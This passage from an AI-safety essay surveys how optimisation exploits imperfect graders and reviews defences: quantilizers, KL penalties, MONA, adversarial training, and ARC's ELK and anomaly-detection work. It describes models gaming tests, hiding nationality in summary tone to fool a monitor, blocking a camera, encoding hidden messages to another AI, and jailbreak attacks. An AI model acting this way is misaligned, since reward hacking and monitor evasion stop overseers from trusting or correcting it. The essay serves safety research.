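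A simple calculation suggests why the detector's accuracy matters. Suppose an honest answer scores 0, an undetected lie scores 1 and a detected lie scores -1. Lying then has a higher average score than honesty whenever the detector catches fewer than half of the lies. If training favours lies that go undetected, the detector will catch a smaller share as training continues, so developers can't rely on the share they measured before training. A fixed set of answers gives the model less opportunity to discover lies that the detector misses, which fits the better results without exploration.

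Cundy and Gleave examined the detector's judgements on one example and found that they depended strongly on whether the answer was true, even for answers unlike its training data. But the detector also relied partly on features unrelated to honesty, and the researchers wrote a misleading answer that fooled it. A learned readout can therefore track the truth well in ordinary use and still make errors that optimisation can exploit.

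A lie detector is much cruder than a direct translator, and reinforcement learning tries only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Nobody has run an exhaustive search against a reader known to be a direct translator, because nobody knows how to confirm that a reader of a large network is one. For now, Cundy and Gleave's results are more informative about the imperfect readers that developers can train than about the ideal one ARC was looking for.

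## Can the search be limited so that it does not reach the exploits?

Developers could still use an imperfect grader if the planner rarely reached the plans that the grader overrates. Brute-force search selects plans only by their score, so it can choose a sequence of actions that no person would ever try. Most proposals for limiting the search start from plans that people consider fairly safe and restrict how far the planner can move away from them.

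### Picking at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a rule with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution that gives each plan a probability, such as how likely a person would be to choose it. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q of that distribution.

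With q = 0.01, a plan in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and every other plan becomes impossible. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

```
Q(a)  ≤  γ(a) / q        for every plan a

so   sum over a of Q(a) × c(a)  ≤  (1/q) × sum over a of γ(a) × c(a)
```

γ(a) is the plan's probability in the base distribution, Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) is any harm the grader overlooks, which is zero or more. The second line follows from multiplying both sides of the first by c(a) and adding up over all plans. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one human plan in a million is a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 choices, even if the grader gives every disaster the top score.

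Take the earlier example in which one plan in a million is an exploit with a true value of −100. A quantilizer does much better there than a large brute-force search, and its results don't depend on how many plans there are:

| q | Expected true value, no exploits | Chance of picking an exploit | Expected true value, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.001% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.01% | 1.9 |
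| 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.00001 | 3.2 | 10% | −7.1 |

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee earns a higher expected score. *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of the work. If developers know only that the base distribution's expected cost is limited, they can't improve on a quantilizer, because all the hidden cost might lie on the plan their rule favours most.

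The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are always losses. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. Suppose half of all human plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects average to zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would pick only from the harmful half if those plans scored higher. When hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only imitating the base distribution (q = 1) gives any guarantee. Carey thought this was the right model for a fully general autonomous task, since even ordinary actions can have enormous consequences. Quantilization might still suit narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, but he thought experiments were needed to find out.

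Repeated choices cause another problem. If the vault quantilizes each of 20 actions separately with q = 0.01, a whole sequence can become 100^20, or 10^40, times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Individually normal actions can form a plan that no person would ever carry out. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, using a standard model with finitely many states and actions. Its algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but a real building would have an enormous number of states.

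### Where would the base distribution come from?

Turner doubts that developers could find a suitable base distribution or a suitable q. He asks whether any q would work if every plan were equally likely. Suppose there are 10^20 action sequences, of which 10^12 are exploits with the highest scores, 10^9 are good plans with the next highest, and the rest achieve nothing. Then no value of q makes a good plan likely. At q = 10^−8 the quantilizer picks only exploits. At q = 10^−7 it picks an exploit 10% of the time, a good plan 0.01% of the time, and a useless plan otherwise.

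The usual reply is to use a distribution of human plans, in which useful plans are common and strange ones are rare. A language model trained to predict human text might supply one. But the vault's owner wanted defences that no human would have devised, and the inequality that limits disasters also limits such defences. If people would propose a brilliant defence once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will pick it at most once in ten billion. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

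Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, answered the question about q. "Soft optimisation" means deliberately selecting less strongly than one could. Gillen's proposal is to measure how reliable the grader is on ordinary plans and let that determine how strongly the planner selects. Taylor had earlier derived a simpler version of this result. If the grader's error on plans from the base distribution has an average size of at most k, then:

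```
expected true value  ≥  (average score of the best fraction q)  −  k/q
```

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score of the top-scoring fraction q is 1 − q/2. When k is 0.001, the guarantee is highest at q = 0.045, where the expected true value is at least 0.955. For a much worse grader, with k = 0.1, the best q rises to 0.45 and the guarantee falls to 0.55. In Gillen's version, which describes uncertainty about the true values in more detail, the best rule sometimes avoids the highest-scoring plans as well as the low-scoring ones.

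So a suitable q can exist if developers can measure k. Gillen suggests measuring it on examples kept out of training, but a test of reasonable size can't establish that disasters are very rare. If developers check 10,000 ordinary plans and find no disasters, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the disaster rate could then still be as high as about 3%. In the SmartVault, people labelling plans from the footage would also miss the tampering.

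One commenter on the post said that this approach limits the damage from Goodhart's curse but doesn't remove the curse, and that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation. Gillen hoped they would be less tempted if a calculation, rather than a person, set q. He also saw soft optimisation as a temporary method for the first advanced AI systems to use while they helped find a more permanent solution. Gillen has since said that most of his writing before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

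### Accepting any plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold. It doesn't favour exploits over honest plans that also pass, but it doesn't avoid them either. MIRI notes the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would be very good at passing the threshold. A quantilizer would be less likely to do this if its base distribution made building a maximiser very unlikely.

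Turner thinks a random plan that scores above a high threshold might still tend to involve building a dangerous AI, for the counting reason given earlier. Capping scores would let some good plans reach the maximum, but he expects many bad plans would reach it too.

The risk from exploits depends on how many honest options pass the threshold with them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that visits every state, then chooses at random among those where it observed a reward above some level. In some states, called corrupt, the observed reward is wrong. The agent's average loss gets close to zero when corrupt states make up a small enough fraction of the total. If 98 honest states and 2 corrupt ones pass, the agent ends up in a corrupt state 2% of the time. If a stricter threshold leaves 3 honest states and the same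 2 corrupt ones, it does so 40% of the time. An owner who sets a high threshold may therefore get a worse result than one who sets a modest one.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

Developers of language models already limit optimisation with KL penalties. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single plan can become, but a KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of that increase, so the penalty can stay small even when one rare plan becomes far more likely.

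A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000. A system limited only by the same KL divergence could raise that probability to about 38%. Even if the disaster started at one in a trillion, the system could raise its probability to about 18%.

The difference matters most when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues' theory, a model added about 20 to its average score, with almost no KL divergence, by making errors over 10,000 much more common. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the chance of such an error from one in 100 million to at most one in a million, so these errors would add no more than 0.02 to the average score.

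A penalty based only on how unlikely the chosen plan is in the base distribution offers even less protection. Carey points out that an agent with such a penalty tends to settle on one fixed plan, whose hidden loss could be unlimited. But a commenter on Gillen's post argued that nearly every reasonable way of limiting a planner is best under some assumption about the grader's errors. Developers then have to decide which assumption is realistic. The KL penalty looks much better if large errors are extremely rare and true value keeps improving.

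Another option is early stopping, which ends the search or the training while the score is still rising. In best-of-n sampling, this means choosing a small n. The chance that a one-in-a-million exploit appears among n plans is at most n in a million, so taking the best of 100 plans limits the probability of disaster as much as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does. This limit holds even if the errors are heavy-tailed. Stopping reinforcement learning at a small KL divergence doesn't give the same protection, because the model may already have learned to produce a very rare answer with a huge error.

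Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the true score a model achieved at a given KL distance. To choose when to stop, developers also need a measure of true value, such as the simulator in which Tian and colleagues ran their planner's plans.

### Distrusting unusual answers

Recent work has tried to use extra computation to select answers more carefully instead of running a larger best-of-n search. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n can perform optimally under strong assumptions about how often the language model writes good answers, but that a large n leads to exploitation of the grader. It proposes a rule whose results don't get worse as the number of samples increases.

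The rule limits the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of how much more likely each answer becomes. A standard inequality shows why this helps:

```
average error on the chosen answer
     ≤  √( 1 + chi-squared )  ×  (root-mean-square error on ordinary answers)
```

For example, for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the first square root is √100 = 10. If the grader's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is 0.02, the grader overrates the chosen answer by at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 on average.

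The two penalties lead to different ways of reweighting answers:

```
KL penalty:            p(a)  =  γ(a) × exp( U(a)/β ) / Z
chi-squared penalty:   p(a)  =  γ(a) × max( 0, (U(a) − λ)/β )
```

U(a) is the answer's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z and λ are constants that make the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability grows exponentially with its score under the KL penalty, but only linearly under the chi-squared penalty. Suppose one answer in a million is an exploit that scores 1, and the rest all score 0.5. If β is 0.05 in both formulas, the KL rule picks an exploit about 2% of the time, and the chi-squared rule does so about 11 times in a million. The β values in the two formulas aren't directly comparable. A larger β would make the KL rule safer, but it would also do less to raise the probability of good answers.

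Once developers fix β, extra samples let the system follow the chi-squared rule more accurately without making it select more strongly. The system still can't find a good answer that the language model almost never writes. The guarantee also requires the average squared error to be finite, but it is infinite for the heavy-tailed errors in Kwa and colleagues' example.

Yu and colleagues tried a different form of pessimism. They trained an additional model on typical answers and lowered an answer's score when that model made large errors on it, which they took as a sign that the answer was unusual. This substantially reduced the damage from larger searches, and they proved that it outperforms best-of-n in a simplified linear setting. However, an exploit that looks typical would escape the penalty, and similar measures did little to identify bad plans in Tian and colleagues' experiments. The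 penalty would also lower the scores of the novel defences that the vault's owner wanted.

### Approving one step at a time

A planner can also judge single actions instead of whole plans. If a vault has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps and chooses each action by its own rating, it compares only 200 options instead of 10^20 plans. Turner noted that this limits the search only while the actions are simple. If an action can be a few paragraphs of English, the number of options is enormous again, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^800 sequences of 200 words.

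Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used this idea to train agents. Shah, who had argued with Turner about graders, was the senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to take a strange first step that makes cheating possible later. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for the overseer's opinion of its future usefulness:

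```
ordinary training, step i:   maximise  r_i + r_(i+1) + ... + r_T
MONA, step i:                maximise  r_i + A_i
```

Here r is the reward at a step, T is the last step, and A is the overseer's approval. Suppose a vault first covers its camera with a picture and then lets the diamond go. In ordinary training, the good footage that follows would reinforce the decision to cover the camera. With MONA, the vault would learn to cover the camera only if the overseer thought doing so was useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current action.

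MONA was tested in three small environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for valid and correct tests, but not for thorough ones. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Under both methods, the model tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

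In a second environment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

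The environment most like the SmartVault was a grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. The agent could push in both boxes and score twice if it blocked the camera with one of them. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, whereas agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent sometimes had to look further ahead to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it did well without cheating.

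This is good evidence that the method removes an incentive, because both kinds of training used the same rewards in the language-model tests. But the environments were designed to show the problem, and the language-model ones had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an earlier objection from Richard Ngo that a model may learn to optimise over long periods even if its training doesn't.

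Approval has to depend on whether the overseer expects an action to help, not on how the action turns out. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the decision-maker read each summary and based approval on how well the copy's decision turned out. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone. A better-informed judge can also reintroduce the problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market to rate the summaries, traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward, and rate the summary highly without telling the overseer why.

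This makes MONA hard to combine with the SmartVault's design. The vault chooses its whole sequence of actions at once, so the entire plan counts as one step and MONA offers no protection. If the vault chose actions one at a time but scored each by simulating the rest of the plan, approval would still depend on simulated outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues say that this gives up most of MONA's benefit. To keep that benefit, the overseer would have to judge each action by understanding why it should help, perhaps after asking a reporter about the present situation.

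MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each expected test and printed the stored answer. David Lindner, another of the researchers, said in a 2025 interview with the podcast AXRP that an agent may still seek approval by bad means within a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately, but they don't know how small that would be for a superhuman agent.

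MONA also limits an agent's ability. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A MONA agent would have struggled to learn that move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so AlphaGo's reward was reliable and the surprising move was safe to reinforce. With an unreliable grader, developers can't easily distinguish such a move from an exploit. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training current systems with MONA, except perhaps where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

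### Deciding which plans to consider

Turner prefers a planner that chooses what to think about and leaves large parts of the plan space unexamined. For example, a person can decide not to talk to a skilled manipulator without evaluating every argument the manipulator could make.

One of Turner's readers described the trade-off in his own decision-making. Considering more plans made him more likely to find an excellent unusual one, but also more likely to find one he wrongly judged to be good. He could adjust how widely he searched, or improve his judgement first and search more widely afterwards.

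The protection this gives depends on the plan generator, as Shah argued. If the generator proposes one exploit per million plans, a planner that considers five plans per decision will encounter an exploit at most once in 200,000 decisions. If it proposes one exploit per 50 plans, the same planner will encounter one in nearly 10% of its decisions. The rate of exploits can also rise when developers train the generator on the plans the planner selected.

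Suppose one in a million of a generator's plans is an exploit, and developers repeatedly retrain the generator to imitate the top-scoring 1% of its own plans. If the exploits always score highest, their share rises to one in 10,000 after the first round, one in 100 after the second, and 100% after the third. Relative to the original generator, the three rounds amount to a single quantilizer with q = 0.000001, so developers would have to calculate the risk from that figure rather than from the more cautious-looking q = 0.01 of each round.

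## Can the grader or translator be made robust enough?

Limiting the search can rule out the unusual defences that the SmartVault's owner wanted. Developers who want to keep those defences have to improve the evaluator instead, so that even a strong search rarely finds a plan that the evaluator overrates.

"Robust" could mean either of these conditions:

```
on every plan:      some good plan g has  U(g) > U(b)  for every bad plan b
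for this planner:   P( this planner picks a bad plan )  ≤  ε
```

U is the score, and ε is the risk the owner will accept. For a brute-force search, the condition must hold for every plan, but Shah asked only that it hold for this planner.

The weaker condition is easier to meet, but it is also more likely to stop holding. Developers would have to test the grader again whenever they gave the planner more training or computing time, because the planner might then find new errors in the grader.

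### Retraining on the planner's latest plans

Developers can use the planner to find and correct the grader's errors. They run the planner, ask people to judge the plans that score highest, retrain the grader on those judgements, and repeat the process. This focuses human effort on the errors that matter, because a strong planner finds rare exploits that random checks would miss.

How robust retraining makes the grader depends on how far each correction generalises. Suppose the grader overrates 1,000 kinds of plan and the planner finds one kind per round. If retraining fixes only that kind, 900 kinds remain after 100 rounds. If retraining instead halves the number of kinds left each round, about one remains after ten rounds.

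People also have to recognise the exploit. If the planner puts a picture in front of the SmartVault's camera and people see only the footage, they will approve the result, and retraining on their labels will make the grader more confident in its mistake. A planner that learns continuously from the grader's scores may also exploit a new error thousands of times before anyone labels the first example.

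### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, developers build an attacker to look for the grader's errors instead of waiting for the planner to find them. They then train the grader on the errors the attacker finds.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two language models against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender's safety training, and the defender learns to resist. The defender is a chat model and not a grader, but the attacker's task is similar to the planner's, since it searches for inputs that a learned model handles wrongly. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

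| Attack | Original model | Earlier training method (Self-RedTeam) | Training against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (readable prompts) | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP (readable prompts) | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG (searches for strings of tokens) | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| The attacker from training | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

This is a large improvement, but the defence focused mainly on readable prompts and helped most against them. GCG, whose strings are often gibberish, still succeeded a quarter of the time.

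A planner also needs only one success. If an attacker could try ten different requests, each with an independent 7.2% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 53% of the time. If each chance were 25.3%, at least one would succeed 95% of the time.

Researchers who defend image classifiers have had similar trouble. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes a cycle in which defenders trained classifiers on images that an attacker had altered in one step, so attackers began altering images in several steps. Defenders then tried defensive distillation, and attackers got around that too. Each defence worked against a particular attack but usually gave little protection against others.

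### Do strong systems become hard to exploit?

Perhaps these models were vulnerable only because they weren't good enough at their tasks. Go is a good test of this idea, because programs play it far better than people do. KataGo, one of the strongest, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a learned network to judge the resulting positions.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how researchers trained adversary programs that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. The adversaries win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, though amateurs can easily beat them. In the best-known trick, KataGo builds a ring of stones and fails to detect that its opponent is about to capture the whole ring.

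*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the known attack to its training, but a newly trained adversary beat that version 91% of the time. The researchers then alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. After nine rounds, the adversary still won 81% of games. They also built a Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. An adversary beat it 78% of the time.

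Some of the defences stopped the old attacks. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on capturing a ring, so the defences hadn't generalised even to attacks very similar to the original. Nobody seems to have published a Go program since then that withstands newly trained adversaries.

This is strong evidence that a skilled system isn't necessarily robust. Go should be an easy case, because its rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and KataGo trained against an opponent that was trying to beat it. A grader for open-ended plans has none of these advantages. However, the adversaries could practise against a fixed version of KataGo without limit. A planner with unrestricted access to its grader could do the same, but developers could limit that access.

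### Several graders and a cautious score

Developers can also train several graders and score each plan by the lowest grade it receives. An exploit then works only if every grader overrates the plan.

Requiring several graders to approve a plan works very well if they err independently. If each of five graders overrates 1% of bad plans, all five will overrate only one bad plan in ten billion, so a search through a million bad plans would almost certainly find none. But if all the graders overrate the same one in 1,000 bad plans for the same reason, a million bad plans will include about 1,000 shared exploits, and adding more graders of the same kind won't remove any of them.

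Graders that learn from the same labels are likely to share errors. Five graders trained on people's reactions to camera footage would all approve the SmartVault's picture. Different training data or sensors would make their errors less similar, though people's blind spots might still affect every set of labels.

Caution can also lead the planner to reject good plans. Suppose four graders give an excellent new defence 0.97, but the fifth, which was trained on nothing like it, gives it 0.6. The planner would instead choose a familiar plan that all five rate at 0.8.

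The same difficulty applies to reporters. Some people suggested that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) train many reporters and keep those that agree. In *ELK prize results*, ARC replied that agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training favours human simulators, most of them may be human simulators, and they will agree with one another.

### Turner's odds

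Turner predicts that developers won't manage to build a secure grader, with about 95% confidence if the planner and grader are equally intelligent and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He also advises against trying to fix the design by adding more graders or making the grader very smart.

The Go results support the idea behind the 90%, since KataGo was a much better player than the programs that beat it. But they provide less evidence about Shah's weaker condition.

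The main hope is that evaluators can improve along with planners. People could use a trustworthy AI to help them judge a slightly more capable one, then use that one to help judge the next. The grader could also use more computing time on a plan than the planner did, and it could examine the planner's reasoning. Cryptography offers an encouraging but limited precedent. Attackers broke one cipher after another for centuries, but some modern ciphers have withstood decades of expert attack. The precedent is limited because those ciphers rely on exact mathematical problems, which a grader that learns from examples doesn't have.

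Several entrants in ARC's prize competition proposed a version of this for reporters. Suppose H(1) is the judgement of an ordinary person, H(2) that of a more careful one, and so on, until the judgements are eventually correct. A reporter trained on the early stages might extrapolate to the truth, but it might also learn to imitate some later stage, H(M), that still misses certain kinds of tampering. Labelling each answer with its stage number doesn't solve this, because a reporter asked about stage one million has never seen such a label and may treat it as an accident.

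### Why nobody can reliably train a direct translator

Since labelled questions can't separate a direct translator from a human simulator, Christiano and colleagues tried to favour the translator with a regulariser, a penalty based on how the reporter works:

```
training minimises:   (error on labelled questions)  +  λ × (penalty)
```

λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, training should prefer the one with the lower penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is always higher for the human simulator.

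Penalising computation time looks like a promising way to favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator can look up the answer in the predictor, while the simulator has to work out everything a person would infer from the footage. But if the predictor is enormous, the lookup may take longer than the simulation. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion steps, and the predictor's Bayes net has 10^13 nodes. A translator that has to read one node in 1,000 needs ten billion steps, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

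Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left more hope than their earlier ones because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. With a well-chosen set of hard questions, this might save enough computation for training to favor the direct translator.

Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on what the predictor computes last. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes at the end, whereas the direct translator can stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. When he tampers with the camera, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will take the diamond, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. The human simulator, which predicts people's beliefs, can therefore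 answer before the direct translator.

#### The random-seed reporter

Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more fails because a reporter can answer at random. It can even keep these answers consistent with one another by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number that determines the output of a random process. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think there was a 95% chance that the diamond was safe and a 5% chance that someone had tampered with the camera. The reporter uses the internal state to pick one of these stories with those probabilities, then answers every question to fit. Its answers vary as the developers wanted but don't depend on what the state represents, so if the diamond is gone, the reporter says so only 5% of the time.

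To rule this out, many entrants proposed rewarding answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers should contain useful information, and randomly chosen stories might be too hard to decode. But the reporter could hide a message to the other AI in its answers. Its answers to twenty yes-or-no questions that people can't answer could encode any of about a million messages.

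Developers could restrict the wording of answers and require them to be consistent, but the reporter could still choose among details that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It could even use its answer about whether anyone tampered with the camera as part of the code.

#### Starting with simpler predictors

Some entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about a simple predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small change from the one before. This resembles the optimistic view, common among machine-learning researchers, that a model honest early in training will tend to stay honest.

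The difficulty comes when a predictor learns a completely new way to make predictions. In the Game of Life, it might begin by reasoning about individual cells and later start reasoning about gliders. The new method may at first contribute only 1% of the forecast, but the translator needs a new set of translations for it. If simulating a person is simpler than learning those translations, training may produce a translator that simulates a person for the new method and still translates the old one directly.

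#### The prizes

ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples that ARC had already listed, even if ARC then found a new one. Most proposals explored ideas that ARC had also considered.

The counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Nobody has reported a large network whose training produced a random-seed reporter, and real predictors may be much easier to translate than the ones ARC imagined. In the original 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. But none of these penalties guarantees that training will produce the right reporter.

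### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

The Alignment Research Center later tried to avoid this choice between reporters. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the predictor expects to see a diamond for the usual reason, rather than asking where the diamond is.

The developers start with many situations in which the diamond stayed in place and nobody touched the cameras. They look for an explanation of why the predictor's calculations keep producing images of a diamond. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a diamond, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it:

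```
unexplained part  =  [ f(x) − average of f on the trusted examples ]
                     − [ the part that the usual explanation accounts for ]
```

f measures some feature of the forecast, such as whether it shows a diamond, and x is the new situation. A large unexplained part counts as an anomaly. The method looks for unusual processing, so an ordinary-looking input can be anomalous if the predictor handles it in a new way.

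If a robber puts up a picture of the diamond, the light no longer comes from the diamond. If he leaves a glass copy, the atoms on the pedestal have changed, and the image stays the same only because he designed the copy to match. Even an atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly. Atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances don't move them far, but here someone removed them all and rebuilt the arrangement.

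This could expose an exploit that the evaluators never thought to ask about, such as Shimi's child AI that tampers with the sensors. The detector would only have to flag that the forecast no longer depended on the diamond in the usual way. The owner could then reject the plan without understanding the trick.

It would not catch every exploit in the earlier table of invented plans. If the predictor wrongly predicts that a steel door will hold, it may make that prediction in exactly the way it does for sound doors. If the vault seals the owner inside, the diamond is still safe for the usual reason. If a predictor forecasts tampered footage by running its ordinary model of an undisturbed room, its calculations may look normal even though the diamond is gone.

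#### False alarms

The harder problem may be good plans that are new. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the vault shoots them down with a swarm of its own. If the trusted examples contain nothing similar, it isn't clear whether the diamond stayed in place "for the usual reason". A former ARC researcher feared that even a new type of drill might set off the alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger cases. They had no working algorithm to settle the disagreement.

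Tampering often fails visibly when someone does only part of it, and ARC has considered using this to detect tampering. Suppose a plan tampers with two cameras in separate steps. Given the plan without one of those steps, the predictor will forecast one camera showing a diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. Removing steps from an honest defence may let the robber succeed, but the cameras should still agree.

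A 20-step plan has about a million possible subsets of steps, so the search for a contradiction would need to be selective. The test could miss a plan to hire someone to do all the tampering. It could also wrongly flag a vault that was protecting both cameras from a robber, because removing half of its defences would let the robber tamper with only one camera.

#### Early tests

Researchers have tried simpler detectors on the "quirky" language models, which answer accurately for "Alice" and use an unreliable rule for "Bob". EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes the task as telling the two behaviours apart without labelled examples of both. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested many detectors on such models. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

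These detectors measure whether a network's activations look unusual, whereas ARC's proposal requires finding an explanation of the normal behaviour. The detectors' failures therefore don't refute the proposal, but they do show that a readily available substitute is far from something the vault's owner could trust.

### ARC's current programme

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three tasks: defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviour, and checking whether a new case fits. It identified the second task as the main technical risk, and most of ARC's recent work concerns that task or simpler versions of it.

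By 2026, anomaly detection was no longer central to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as optional and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Its author can't explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

The main effort now is to estimate how often a network will behave in a certain way without having to observe the behavior. If this worked for a grader, developers could estimate the rate of exploits as rare as one in a million without testing millions of plans, and then train the grader to reduce that estimate.

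ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it doesn't rely on unseen cases resembling the ones already seen. For example, suppose someone tests 100 of the numbers below 2^30 and finds that 60 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling gives an estimate of 60% for all the numbers below 2^30. A mechanistic estimator might start from a general argument that the answer should be about half. It would count the 100 tested numbers exactly and keep the estimate of one half for the rest, which leaves the total at almost exactly 50%. Mechanistic estimates protect against a system that behaves well on every test and badly elsewhere, but their accuracy depends on the argument behind them.

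ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron, when the inputs follow a normal distribution. It has launched a public contest to improve its methods for such networks.

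A trained grader is a much harder case, because training gives its weights a structure that random weights lack. ARC plans to record that structure as training creates it. Cryptography suggests that nobody could recover all of it from the finished weights, as with the hidden flaws that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied. ARC has spent little time on real-world inputs or on deciding what behaviour to train for.

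Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding such explanations will be practical, which he gives less than even odds. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* finds hope in the fact that similar doubts would once have applied to training itself. A network has too few parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, yet training somehow finds the general rule.

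Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
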